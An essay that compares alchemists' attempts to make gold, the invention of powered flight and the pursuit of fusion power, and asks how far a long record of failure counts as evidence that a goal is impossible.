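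The search also had useful results. Alchemists improved the apparatus for distillation and found the strong mineral acids, including the mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acid that dissolves gold. In 1669 Hennig Brand, a Hamburg alchemist who hoped to extract the philosopher's stone from urine, boiled down a large quantity of it and discovered phosphorus. This was an important discovery, but it carried almost no information about gold. Anyone who heats the residue of urine strongly enough will get phosphorus, whether or not lead can become gold, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. (In the 1960s the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus accused AI researchers of a similar confusion between early successes and progress towards their goal.)

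Augustus the Strong, the ruler of Saxony, held Johann Friedrich Böttger captive from 1701 to make gold for him, but Böttger never produced any. Böttger also worked with the scientist Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus on hard porcelain, which only East Asian potters could then make. They succeeded by 1708, and a factory opened at Meissen in 1710. Böttger brought the same skill and the same kind of furnace to both problems, so Augustus could not have judged from the quality of his work which goal was within reach. With porcelain, a trial could fail by a little, because the clay might crack or stay porous, and the next mixture could be better.

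### How gold-making lost its standing

Principe found no evidence that an experiment or a new theory put an end to gold-making. The theoretical arguments against transmutation hardly changed between the thirteenth century and the seventeenth, and alchemists had long known them. In the decades before the 1720s, when gold-making vanished from respectable chemistry, its critics increasingly turned to ridicule and accusations of fraud, neither of which was new. Nicolas Lemery's popular textbook used both in its 1679 edition.

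Principe's explanation centres on the Académie Royale des Sciences in Paris, which gave chemistry its first stable institutional home. Chemists had a poor reputation. Playwrights mocked them as cheats, and the police arrested some for poisoning. The Académie's administrators wanted a respectable science, so they separated "chemistry" from the disreputable parts of the subject, which they called "alchemy".

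Governments had their own reasons to oppose gold-making. England made it a felony in 1404 to "multiply" gold or silver. Jean-Baptiste Colbert, the minister who founded the Académie in 1666, forbade its members to work on the philosopher's stone, and two of his successors repeated the ban. One successor explained in 1692 that the king did not want people to think his coins contained manufactured gold. Principe infers that Louis XIV feared for the value of the currency.

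The chemists took little notice. Samuel Cottereau Duclos, the Académie's foremost chemist in its early years, looked for the stone in the Académie's laboratory. Wilhelm Homberg, its chief chemist from 1691 to 1715, worked with the king's nephew, Philippe d'Orléans. Their first experiments with a huge burning lens made by Tschirnhaus were attempts to turn silver into gold with sunlight. Homberg later claimed in print to have converted some mercury into gold.

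When Homberg died, the Académie's secretary, Bernard de Fontenelle, wrote in the official obituary that he had been too capable to aspire to the philosopher's stone. Fontenelle kept up his campaign against gold-making for years. In 1722, Homberg's former student Étienne-François Geoffroy read the Académie a paper on the tricks of fraudulent gold-makers. One well-known trick used a crucible with a false bottom that hid real gold.

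Principe at first regarded the 1720s as a sudden and definitive end to the attempt to make gold, but later archival work contradicted this. According to *Rêves d'or*, nearly all the Académie's chemists either kept trying to make gold until about 1770 or at least defended the possibility, but now in private. Geoffroy's own notes show that he remained interested. Guillaume-François Rouelle, one of the most important chemists of the century, kept a secret laboratory in Paris for making gold and told his students that the most learned chemists believed in transmutation. The Economist's *Alchemists ancient and modern* (2024) adds that Principe could find no paper from the period that even tried to refute transmutation.

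So the public disgrace of gold-making was a poor guide to what experts thought. Principe concludes that gold-making did not disappear for scientific reasons, but that may go slightly too far. Fontenelle had no decisive experiment against it, but after centuries of effort its defenders had no successful demonstration either, and this made them easier to ridicule.

Chemists had new reasons in the nineteenth century to hope that gold could be made. Antoine Lavoisier had listed the metals as elements in 1789 only because nobody had managed to decompose them, so someone might still do it. By 1850 there were about sixty known elements, and many chemists thought this was too many for all to be fundamental. Atomic weights also seemed to be whole multiples of the weight of hydrogen, as if every element were condensed hydrogen. Jean-Baptiste Dumas, one of the leading chemists in France, argued in 1851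 that metals were compounds.

The next year Cyprien-Théodore Tiffereau, a chemist back from Mexico, told the Académie that he had made gold there. It invited him to speak and appointed three eminent chemists, including Dumas, to examine the claim. Tiffereau said that he had exposed an alloy of copper and silver to nitric acid and sunlight, and that on three occasions the alloy had become pure gold. He could not repeat this in France. He suggested that French sunlight was too weak, and decades later he suggested that Mexican microbes had helped.

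The assay table offers a simpler explanation. Nitric acid dissolves copper and silver but leaves gold, and natural silver often contains some gold. Tiffereau may only have separated gold that was already in his silver. In 2015 Principe found a sealed packet of Tiffereau's gold in the Académie's archives, with an inscription dating it to 1846. It came from a batch of about three grams, and the largest pieces are the size of a pinhead. When Principe wrote *Rêves d'or*, he was still waiting for permission to analyse it.

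### Why a furnace cannot make gold

The number of protons in an atom's nucleus determines which element it is. Gold has 79, mercury 80 and lead 82. Chemical reactions can make or break compounds by rearranging the electrons outside the nucleus, but they don't change the number of protons in any atom.

Changing one element into another takes far more energy than a chemical reaction. Breaking a chemical bond usually takes a few electronvolts (an electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from a one-volt battery). In a furnace at 1,200°C, the average energy of motion of an atom in a gas is about 0.2 electronvolts. Knocking one neutron out of a mercury nucleus takes about 9 million electronvolts, nearly fifty million times as much, and a better furnace or a purer acid would hardly have reduced the gap. By this measure alchemists made essentially no progress in fifteen centuries, but nobody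 could have measured the gap before physicists discovered the nucleus in 1911.

Dumas and the alchemists were partly right, because metals do share ingredients. Every nucleus heavier than ordinary hydrogen consists of protons and neutrons, which is why many atomic weights are close to whole numbers. Their mistake was to expect that chemical reactions could separate these ingredients.

### Gold from nuclear reactions

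In 1941 the physicists Sherr, Bainbridge and Anderson made gold at Harvard by bombarding mercury with fast neutrons. Parisi and Azad (2026), in *Self-subsidizing Mercury Remediation with Fusion Reactors*, credit them with the first observation of a reaction that leads to ordinary gold. A fast neutron hits a nucleus of mercury-198, a form of mercury with 198 protons and neutrons in total, and knocks out a neutron. This leaves mercury-197, which is unstable and has a half-life of 64 hours. When it decays, the nucleus captures one of its own atom's electrons and a proton becomes a neutron, which produces gold-197, the only stable form of gold. The physicists could directly detect only the radioactive gold they made, because the quantities were too small to weigh and they identified the products by their radiation. Popular accounts usually overlook the stable gold and say that all the gold made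 in 1941 was radioactive.

In 1980 a team at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, including the Nobel laureate Glenn Seaborg, fired carbon and neon nuclei at bismuth. Bismuth has 83 protons, four more than gold, and some collisions turned it into gold by knocking off four protons. Popular accounts put the yield at several thousand atoms. Seaborg estimated that gold from this process would cost more than a quadrillion dollars an ounce.

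In May 2025 the ALICE Collaboration's *2025 alchemy* (2025) reported a measurement of gold production at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, near Geneva. When two lead nuclei nearly collide there, their electromagnetic fields can knock three protons out of one of them and turn it into gold. According to CERN, the collider's four main experiments created about 86 billion gold nuclei from 2015 to 2018, weighing 29 picograms (trillionths of a gram) in total. The collider produces at most about 89,000 gold nuclei a second at ALICE, and at that rate it would take about a billion years to make a gram. Nobody could have collected the gold, because each nucleus hit the equipment almost immediately and broke apart.

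Two months later Marathon Fusion, a company in San Francisco, published a proposal to make gold in bulk. Rutkowski, Harter and Parisi (2025), in *Scalable Chrysopoeia via (n, 2n) Reactions Driven by Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Neutrons*, propose putting mercury around the core of a fusion power plant, so that neutrons from the fusion fuel would drive the 1941 reaction. These neutrons carry 14.1 million electronvolts, well above the 9 million needed, while most neutrons from ordinary nuclear reactors fall far short of that. A fusion plant of this type already needs a material that multiplies neutrons, because it has to make its own tritium fuel. Mercury could serve as that material and also yield gold.

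In their simulation, a plant producing 1.5 gigawatts of heat starts with 622 tonnes of mercury-198 and makes about 2.9 tonnes of gold a year, or roughly 2 tonnes per gigawatt. Predicted yields from earlier proposals for fusion plants, which relied on slow neutrons, were about a tenth as large. The gold would contain traces of a radioactive isotope, so it would need about 14 years in storage before it could be shipped without a radioactive label, and nearly 18 before an ounce was less radioactive than a banana.

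In October Marathon Fusion (2026) announced that it had turned mercury into stable gold with fusion neutrons, at ten times CERN's record. The reaction is well established, so this is easy to believe, but the amount of gold is harder to judge. According to EconoTimes' *Marathon Fusion Claims Mercury-to-Gold Test, but Gives No Yield* (2026), the company did not state the yield or which CERN figure it had beaten. Ten times CERN's total would be 290 picograms, while ten times its peak rate, sustained for a year, would give about 9,000 picograms (9 billionths of a gram). The company also published radiation measurements, which Business Today's *Mercury to gold* describes as useful for identifying isotopes but not for establishing the quantity or purity of the gold. The result still had no independent confirmation in late November, according to 24 Chasa's *От живак*.

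The main obstacle is now the fusion plant. Marathon is building a reactor to produce one kilowatt of fusion power. If it made gold as efficiently as the simulated plant, it would produce about 2 grams a year, worth a few hundred dollars. *Isotope Production in Fusion Systems*, an earlier paper from the company, predicts that small machines will earn money from rarer isotopes instead, and that gold will follow once large plants exist.

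Making gold on a large scale would also affect its price, so Louis XIV's worry about his currency would apply here too. Rutkowski and colleagues think that gold could subsidise terawatts of fusion power without saturating the market. But generating one terawatt of heat would produce about 2,000 tonnes of gold a year, more than half of what the world's mines produced in 2025. Parisi and Azad value the world's extractable mercury, as raw material for gold, at about $174 trillion at the present gold price. But that mercury could yield over a million tonnes of gold, while known underground reserves hold only about 59,000 tonnes.

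### Failure, or success as chemistry

The subtitle of *Gold, Secrecy, and Prestige*, another review of Principe's book, published in Distillations, raises the question of whether alchemists disappeared or "just change their coats". There is a good case that they became chemists, since the Académie's gold-makers and its chemists were largely the same people and used the same furnaces and acids for both kinds of work. On this reading, alchemy was a slow success that over fifteen centuries produced a science far more valuable than gold.

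This reading changes the goal after the result is known. Able people who experiment for centuries will almost certainly discover something. If by-products count as success, hardly any long effort can fail, and calling an effort a success doesn't help anyone decide whether to continue it. Augustus benefited from porcelain, but he could have had it without paying for a search for gold.

The other reading, that the goal was impossible, is true only of chemical methods. People made gold by nuclear reactions thirty years after the discovery of the nucleus. The centuries of failure were evidence that furnaces and acids could not make gold, but they provided very little evidence about methods that nobody had yet imagined. A forecaster in 1700 who declared that people would never turn mercury into gold would have been wrong.

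In 1700, no one could have proved that making gold by chemistry was impossible. But an observer could already see that no process worked on demand and that the famous successes depended on people who could not be questioned again. In 1666, for example, an anonymous traveller apparently made gold at the house of the physician Johann Friedrich Helvetius in The Hague. The observer could also have noticed that the alchemists' real discoveries had not increased the yield of gold. This was enough to justify serious doubt, but it did not convince Boyle, who knew the evidence as well as anyone and still believed in the philosopher's stone when he died in 1691.

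## Powered flight

On 17 December 1903 Orville Wright flew for 12 seconds above a beach in North Carolina. People had been trying to fly since at least the eleventh century, when a monk at Malmesbury in England is said to have jumped from a tower with wings and broken his legs. Balloons had carried passengers since 1783, but no heavier-than-air machine was of practical use until the Wrights built one in 1905. The inventors of the aeroplane therefore had nothing to sell until the very end, whereas mine owners had paid for steam engines while engineers were still improving them.

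In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wilbur Wright (1901) gave a good reason why shipbuilders could start with a weak engine and work upwards, while the builder of a flying machine had to get nearly everything right before it left the ground. A boat that makes 40 miles an hour with 1,000 horsepower will still make 4 miles an hour with one horsepower, but an aeroplane that flies at 50 miles an hour with 1,000 horsepower may need 500 to stay up at all. Before 1903, an observer had no customers to count and no performance measure like the duty of a steam engine to follow, and could only ask whether anyone was solving the separate parts of the problem.

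### Flapping wings and fixed wings

For most of those centuries inventors copied the flapping of birds. George Cayley, a Yorkshire landowner, explained in *On Aerial Navigation* (1809) why a man with wings on his arms would fail. He wrote that the chest muscles provide more than two-thirds of a bird's muscular strength, but perhaps a tenth of a man's. He still thought that a man who used his entire strength might fly, because he had read that a Viennese watchmaker named Degen had done it. The reports did not mention that a balloon held up most of Degen's weight.

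Cayley's more important idea was to separate the jobs that a flapping wing does at once. A fixed wing would provide lift, another device would provide thrust, and a tail would steer. History of Information dates the separation of thrust from lift to 1799. By 1809 Cayley had an unmanned glider that sailed down from a hilltop in whatever direction he set the rudder.

Cayley also worked out how much power the scheme needed. A man and machine weighing 200 pounds, with 200 square feet of wing, would need 21 pounds of thrust to stay up at 35 feet per second. That is 735 foot-pounds a second, or about 1.3 horsepower, counting only the wing's air resistance. His rough estimate was that a light steam engine, with coal and water for an hour, would weigh 163 pounds per horsepower. At that rate, it would have weighed more than the man and machine together.

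Fixed wings did not quickly prove better than flapping wings. Octave Chanute, an engineer in Chicago who collected records of past attempts, wrote in *Aeroplanes* (1892) that nearly all experiments with fixed wings had also been "flat failures". He preferred them because tests suggested that they could carry 133 to 200 pounds per horsepower, compared with about 77 for flapping wings. Five years later he rated the two as equal in lift and preferred fixed wings only because they left more of the weight for the engine. Flapping flight was hopeless when powered by muscle, but by then Lawrence Hargrave, an experimenter in Australia, had flown small models with engine-driven flapping wings.

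### What an observer could see in 1890

Anyone who had read Cayley could see that powered flight needed a light engine. Chanute reported in *Octave Chanute's Gliding Experiments* (1897) that the lightest steam engines in use in 1890 weighed 60 pounds per horsepower and the lightest petroleum engines 88. The Wrights later asked manufacturers for an 8-horsepower engine weighing no more than 200 pounds, or 25 pounds per horsepower, for a machine that would weigh about 600 pounds with its pilot. At 60 pounds per horsepower, the engine alone would have weighed 480 pounds. But engines were quickly getting lighter. By 1897 Hargrave, Hiram Maxim in England and Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, had built steam engines that weighed between 7 and 10 pounds per horsepower.

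Control was the other problem that had to be solved before powered flight was possible, and in 1890 it was much harder to recognize. Cayley believed he had solved it, but Chanute concluded otherwise after reviewing two or three centuries of failures. His *Opening Address* (1893) to a conference on aerial navigation attributed at least three-quarters of those failures to a lack of balance. The evidence for this existed in 1890, but hardly anyone had put it together.

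A third difficulty was an error in engineering textbooks that most engineers did not notice. A formula derived from Isaac Newton's work gave only a tenth to a twentieth of the true air pressure on a surface at a very small angle to the wind, as a wing is in flight. Someone who trusted it would have thought flight far harder than it was. Langley published better measurements in 1891.

### Engines first, or balance first

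In the 1890s experimenters disagreed about what to do next. Maxim and Langley began with power. Maxim spent $100,000 on an 8,000-pound machine that lifted off the ground, went out of control and was never developed further. In 1896 an unmanned, steam-driven model built by Langley flew more than half a mile over the Potomac and came down in the river. The flight was strong evidence that an engine could keep a fixed wing in the air, but it did not test whether an aircraft could carry a pilot, cope with gusty wind or land on the ground.

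Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, worked first on balance. From 1891 he made about two thousand glides from hills on fixed wings, shifting his body to keep his weight under the centre of lift. The Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle business in Dayton, Ohio, estimated that the glides were so short that he had spent only about five hours in the air when he died in a crash in 1896. They compared this to riding a bicycle through a crowded city after five hours' practice, done ten seconds at a time over five years.

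In *The Early History of the Airplane*, Wright and Wright explain that they sided with Lilienthal but rejected his method of control, which relied on the pilot shifting his body. A pilot can move his body only so far, while the force of a gust grows with the size of the wing. They decided to twist the wings instead, so that one side met the air at a greater angle than the other and lifted more. The wind that had upset the machine would provide the force to right it, however large the machine was. A small movable surface in front of the wings would point the nose up or down.

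### The glider that would not lift

The first glider, in 1900, obeyed its controls well but lifted too little. For 1901 the brothers nearly doubled the wing area, to 308 square feet, and gave the wing the curve that Lilienthal had used for his tables. The standard formula for lift multiplied a coefficient for air pressure, the square of the wind speed in miles an hour, the wing area in square feet, and a factor for the shape and angle of the wing. For a wing tilted by three degrees in a 17-mile wind, the accepted values give:

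0.005 × 17² × 308 × 0.545 = 243 pounds

The glider and its operator weighed 240 pounds, so this should have been just enough to hold them up. In fact, such a wind would not hold up the empty machine, which weighed 100 pounds.

Wilbur Wright blamed several errors at once. The wind gauge read nearly 15% too high. The coefficient of 0.005, which bore the name of John Smeaton, the same engineer who surveyed the Newcastle steam engines, was at least 20% too large. Lilienthal's factor of 0.545 was nearly 50% too large. With all three corrected, the result is:

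0.00417 × 14.8² × 308 × 0.363 = 102 pounds

Placing one wing above the other reduced lift a little further. These corrections were first estimates, but together they explain the shortfall, so the coefficient need not have been wrong. Cayley's own measurements, published in 1809, give a coefficient of about 0.0039, yet the larger figure was still standard ninety years later.

The books were also wrong about balance. They taught that a wing's centre of lift moves forward as the angle between the wing and the wind decreases. The 1901 glider tended to dive or climb, and the brothers found out why by flying its upper wing alone as a kite. On a curved wing, the centre of lift reverses direction at small angles and moves backward. After they flattened the curve, the glider handled well and flew as far as 389 feet.

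### The wind tunnel and the rear rudder

The Wright brothers began with "absolute faith in the existing scientific data", but discarded that data after 1901. In Dayton they built a wind tunnel, a box through which a fan blew air over small model wings, and measured the lift of nearly 50 wing shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees in steps of 2.5 degrees.

The Wright brothers found that wind pressed harder on a square plate at 30 degrees than at 45, which contradicted all earlier measurements. They checked the result with a weather vane made of two plates set at 80 degrees to each other. If the result was right, the vane could not point steadily into the wind, because as soon as it wavered, the plate at the smaller angle would be under greater pressure and push the vane further round. The vane turned away from the wind as predicted.

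The last part of the control system solved another unexpected problem. When the pilot twisted the wings in free flight, the side that should have risen sometimes sank, and the machine turned the wrong way. The side with the greater angle also had more air resistance, so it slowed down and lost more lift than it had gained. A fixed fin at the back made this dangerous. A movable rear rudder that worked together with the twisting fixed the problem and let the pilot control all three kinds of rotation: nose up or down, one wing up or down, and nose left or right.

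In September and October 1902 the brothers made nearly a thousand glides with the new machine, some of more than 600 feet and some in winds of 36 miles an hour. They applied for a patent in March 1903, before they had flown with an engine.

### Four flights

No manufacturer offered a suitable engine, so the brothers and their mechanic, Charles Taylor, built one in their workshop and had it running within six weeks. Its output settled at 12 horsepower, which was 50% more than they needed, though they later learned that an engine of its size should have produced more than twice as much. The propellers took longer because marine engineers had no theory that the brothers could borrow. After months of argument, they treated a propeller as a wing moving in a spiral and calculated its shape from their wind-tunnel tables. The resulting propeller turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work,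 about a third more than Maxim or Langley had managed.

On 14 December the Wrights tried to fly from a slope, but the aircraft stalled after three and a half seconds. Three days later they took off from level ground. The figures come from Orville's diary, reprinted in Smithsonian Education's *First Flight*, and from the chronology in the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Wilbur and Orville Wright*.

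| Pilot | Start | Time in the air | Distance over the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orville | 10:35 | about 12 seconds | 120 feet |
| Wilbur | 11:20 | about 12 seconds | about 175 feet |
| Orville | 11:40 | 15 seconds | just over 200 feet |
| Wilbur | 12:00 | 59 seconds | 852 feet |

The Wright brothers were flying into a wind of more than 20 miles an hour, so their last flight covered over half a mile relative to the air. A gust then rolled the machine over and wrecked it. The brothers took almost two more years to stop later versions from tipping over in tight turns.

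### Newcomb and The New York Times

The Wrights recalled that by 1900 the public classed believers in flight with inventors of perpetual motion. Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer, made the scientific case against flight in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901). He pointed out that doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area, so the smallest machine should succeed first. He thought a watchmaker would build that machine and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect. Carrying a man, he thought, would require a new metal or a new force.

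He repeated the argument in The Independent on 22 October 1903. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints a passage in which he imagines a pilot moving at several hundred feet per second and wonders how he is "ever going to stop". In his most famous sentence, he declares that "no possible combination" of known materials, machinery and forces could make a practicable machine for flying long distances. The version in Newcomb's *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* dates from 1906, by which time the Wrights had flown more than six miles without landing.

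Newcomb's scaling law is correct, and the Wrights had run into it as boys when they built larger copies of a toy helicopter. But lift also rises with the square of the speed, so a machine of twice the size can stay up by flying about 41% faster if its engine has the power. Everything then depends on how much the engine weighs, and neither essay gives a figure, although Chanute had published several. The worry about stopping was out of date as well. Lilienthal had landed about two thousand times, and Wilbur's 1901 lecture described gliding at 24 miles an hour, or 35 feet per second, and landing without injury. Newcomb reasoned carefully about a machine that nobody was building. (He thought large airships more promising, which was a respectable opinion for another thirty years.)

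The New York Times had less of an argument. On 7 October 1903 Langley's full-size machine, with his assistant Charles Manly aboard, slid off its launching ramp into the Potomac. Two days later the paper's editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with none ten thousand, so mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working machine in one to ten million years. The writer made up the numbers to mock Langley, but the doubt was sincere. The Wrights began assembling their machine at Kitty Hawk the day the editorial appeared. Langley's second attempt, on 8 December, also failed, and Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) quotes the paper advising him two days later to stop wasting his time and money.

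### Whether centuries of failure were good grounds

Newcomb's historical argument was better than his physics. He wrote that people almost never solve a problem that defeated their predecessors unless they discover some agency their predecessors had not conceived of. This fairly describes gold-making, which had to wait for the discovery of the nucleus. It fits flight badly, because Cayley had conceived of a light engine in 1809 and had said what it would make possible. Flight needed a better component, and engineers were already making it.

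The failures before 1890 were very weak evidence against the feasibility of powered flight. No engine could yet lift itself and a pilot, so attempts would have failed whether or not powered flight was feasible, and the likelihood ratio was close to 1. Those centuries of failure were strong evidence against flapping by muscle, but serious experimenters were no longer proposing that by 1903.

The failures after 1890 deserve more weight, because Maxim and Langley did have light engines. News of Langley's plunge gave readers some reason to think worse of machines like his. It provided little evidence about the Wrights' approach, which began with control, the problem Maxim and Langley had left until last. Birds were evidence too, since they showed that something heavier than air could fly, and alchemists had no comparable example. Newcomb objected that no bird carries a 150-pound man, but gliders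 had carried men since 1891.

A poor record under one approach is therefore weak evidence about another approach that removes a known obstacle. The obstacle has to be known, because otherwise the defender of any failing project could dismiss its record by announcing a new method. Alchemists changed their recipes for centuries and could never identify what was stopping them. Chanute named the obstacles to flight in print, and people could test progress on each one separately, by running an engine on a test bench or flying a glider in a strong wind.

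Chanute's opinions show how much an observer could predict from that information. In 1893 he advised inventors to experiment at their own expense, because commercial success was too distant to justify taking other people's money. By 1897 he counted ten problems, considered six roughly solved, and thought it "almost certain" that people would eventually fly, though perhaps only after a long time. He was wrong about how they would do it, since he had been working on a glider designed to balance itself, but in June 1903 he told the Wrights that a machine balanced by its pilot would probably succeed first.

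## Nuclear fusion

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. It powers the sun, and the United States used it in a bomb in 1952. Since about that time, physicists have tried to release the energy slowly enough to generate electricity, but by December 2026 no fusion power station had sold any. Unlike the alchemists, physicists have long known roughly how far they were from their goal. In 1955 John Lawson, an engineer at the British atomic laboratory at Harwell, calculated the conditions a useful reactor would need. Experimenters have since come tens of thousands of times closer to those conditions.

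### Density, temperature and time

Most plans use deuterium and tritium as fuel, which are heavy forms of hydrogen with one and two neutrons respectively. When a deuterium nucleus and a tritium nucleus merge, they produce a helium nucleus with 3.5 million electronvolts of energy and a neutron with 14.1 million. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse in useful numbers only at around 100 million °C or more. At such temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from the nuclei. Physicists measure its temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 11.6 million °C.

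The neutrons fly out of the plasma, but the helium nuclei can stay and heat it. Ignition is the point at which this heating covers all the losses, so that the plasma needs no heat from outside. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, extend Lawson's calculation to a steady plasma that also leaks heat. For each cubic metre, ignition requires:

n²⟨σv⟩E/4 ≥ C n²√T + 3nT/τ

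The left side is the heating. Here n is the density of nuclei, ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily they fuse at temperature T, and E is the energy of the helium nucleus. On the right, the first term is the energy lost as radiation (C is a constant) and the second is the heat that leaks out. The energy confinement time, τ, measures how slowly the plasma leaks. Dividing by n² and rearranging gives the Lawson criterion:

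nτ ≥ 3T / (⟨σv⟩E/4 − C√T)

Multiplying both sides by T gives a condition on the triple product of density, temperature and confinement time. The lowest value that allows ignition is 2.9 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³, at a temperature of 14 keV. At that temperature, a plasma with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, far thinner than air, would need a confinement time of about 2.1 seconds. Below 4.3 keV, radiation removes more energy than the helium supplies, so ignition is impossible at any density.

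Tokamaks and stellarators hold a low-density plasma in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field for seconds or longer. A tokamak shapes part of that field by driving an electric current through the plasma, while a stellarator uses twisted coils outside the plasma. Laser fusion compresses a fuel pellet to a very high density for about a ten-billionth of a second.

Density and confinement time can make up for each other, but neither can make up for a low temperature. MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, passed 10²¹ in 2018, more than any tokamak has reached. But its plasma was at only 2.6 keV, too cold to come near breakeven.

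### Twenty-six years of growth, then a stall

The table gives triple products for selected magnetic machines, in units of 10¹⁸ keV·s/m³. The figures come from Wurzel and Hsu (2025), *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, or are calculated from the densities, temperatures and times they list.

| Year | Machine | Triple product |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet tokamak | 0.02 |
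| 1974 | TFR, French tokamak | 1.3 |
| 1978 | Alcator A, US tokamak | 24 |
| 1984 | Alcator C, US tokamak | 120 |
| 1991 | JET, European tokamak in England | 610 |
| 1995 | TFTR, US tokamak | 790 |
| 1997 | JET | 470 |
| 2017 | Wendelstein 7-X, German stellarator | 62 |
| 2023 | JET | 140 |
| | Ignition at 14 keV | 2,900 |

The tokamak record rose about 40,000-fold between 1969 and 1995, doubling every 1.7 years on average. Observers had good reason to trust the early figures, because British physicists took their own laser equipment to Moscow in 1969 and confirmed T-3's temperature. By 1995 the record was within a factor of 3.7 of ignition, and someone who extended the average trend would have expected ignition around 1998.

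That record still stands. A careful observer could have noticed the slowdown before 1995, because after 1984 the doubling time had lengthened from 14 months to four years. The comparison with the threshold also made TFTR look closer to ignition than it was. TFTR reached its record at 43 keV, where ignition needs a higher triple product than at 14 keV, and the threshold assumes a uniform plasma without impurities.

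Physicists kept learning during the stall. JET's 2021 and 2023 campaigns aimed to lengthen pulses and rehearse conditions for ITER, its much larger international successor. JET produced 59 megajoules (MJ) of fusion energy in one pulse in 2021 and 69 MJ in another in 2023, both records at the time for a magnetic machine. In May 2025 Wendelstein 7-X set a record triple product for long pulses and sustained it for 43 seconds. WEST, a French tokamak, had sustained a much less demanding plasma for 22 minutes that February.

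A power station needs long pulses, so these results reduce an obstacle. Two results from 2026 are harder to assess. World Nuclear News' *Latest MAST Upgrade experiments achieve milestones* (2026) reports a record plasma pressure in MAST Upgrade, a British tokamak, but the record is only for that machine. General Fusion, a Canadian company, more than tripled the temperature of a plasma by crushing it with a lithium liner. According to OKDIARIO's *A Canadian fusion machine just tripled its plasma temperature*, the plasma reached 0.72 keV, and the company's next targets are 1 keV and 10 keV.

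### Energy gain

The triple product only indicates how close a plasma is to producing useful energy. Scientific energy gain, Q, measures energy output directly, as the fusion energy released divided by the heating energy delivered to the plasma, or to the target in a laser experiment.

| Date | Machine | Delivered | Fusion output | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1991 | JET | 14 MW | 1.7 MW | 0.12 |
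| October 1997 | JET | 26 MW | 16 MW | 0.63 |
| September 2013 | National Ignition Facility | 1.8 MJ | 0.014 MJ | 0.01 |
| August 2021 | National Ignition Facility | 1.9 MJ | 1.3 MJ | 0.69 |
| December 2022 | National Ignition Facility | 2.05 MJ | 3.15 MJ | 1.5 |
| October 2023 | JET | 35 MW | 13 MW | 0.37 |
| April 2025 | National Ignition Facility | 2.08 MJ | 8.6 MJ | 4.13 |

Newspapers could truthfully report that JET produced record energy in 2023, even though its gain (Q) was lower than in 1997.

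The National Ignition Facility (NIF) is a laser at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which does nuclear weapons research. Its beams heat the inside of a small metal can until it gives off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the surface of a fuel capsule, and the rest of the capsule's shell implodes and compresses the fuel. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), Livermore's director recalled that the physicist John Nuckolls originally predicted that about 1,000 joules of laser light would be enough. The first shot to pass Q = 1, about sixty years later, used two million joules.

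NIF's output rose unevenly, by about 600-fold in under twelve years. Once the centre of the fuel ignites, the burn spreads into the colder fuel around it, so a small improvement in the implosion can multiply the output. The Russian report *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026) describes one such improvement. The carbon shell around the fuel contains tungsten, which keeps X-rays from heating the fuel too early. In the old design, the tungsten layer had sharp edges, where instabilities could start and mix shell material into the fuel. Designers made the tungsten concentration rise and fall gradually across the layer, and the yield rose to as much as 2.2 times that of the closest comparable shot.

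The April 2025 record still stood in late November 2026. In *National Ignition Facility Update*, NIF's director, Brunton (2026), reported that optics damage had forced a temporary cut in laser energy to 1.9 MJ, and blamed delays in maintenance funding.

### From the target to the power station

Scientific gain leaves out the electricity that runs the laser. NIF's capacitors deliver 400 MJ of stored electrical energy for each shot, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and about 2 MJ of laser light reaches the target. The laser is therefore about 0.5% efficient. For the shot of December 2022, the two kinds of gain are:

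Target gain: 3.15 / 2.05 = 1.5

Gain on the electricity: 3.15 / 400 = 0.008

The best shot raises the second figure to 8.6/400, or about 0.02. The physicist Matt Strassler puts the electricity at about 300 MJ instead, and complains in *Fusion Confusion* (2022) that the announcement left it out. By his figure, the best shot returned 3% of the electricity used. The energy returned is still heat, and a steam turbine would turn only about 40% of it into electricity. To replace the 400 MJ it used, NIF would have to release 1,000 MJ per shot, about 116 times its record.

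The complaint is fair about the headlines but less damaging to laser fusion as a whole. NIF's builders wanted a weapons laboratory and did not try to make the laser efficient. Wurzel and Hsu's formula for a power station separates the obstacles:

electricity sold / electricity fed back = 0.4 × e × (Q + 1) − 1

Here e is the efficiency of the laser or other heating system, and 0.4 is the efficiency of the turbine. A negative result means that the station uses more electricity than it makes. If NIF's laser were 10% efficient, as Wurzel and Hsu expect a power station's laser to be, the best shot would give 0.4 × 0.1 × 5.13 − 1 = −0.79. The station would generate only about a fifth of the electricity it used. With a gain of 100 the result is about 3, so the station could sell three units of electricity for every one it used. Laser fusion therefore needs a laser about twenty times as efficient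 as NIF's and a gain about 24 times the record. Tokamaks heat their plasma more efficiently, and Wurzel and Hsu think a gain of about 20 would be enough for them.

They suggest that fusion's "Kitty Hawk moment" will come when a machine releases as much fusion energy as it draws in electricity. This test is stricter than passing Q = 1, but the comparison still overstates what fusion would have achieved. The Wrights' 1903 machine flew briefly, and flight was what later buyers wanted, whereas a fusion machine that passed this test would still have no electricity to sell.

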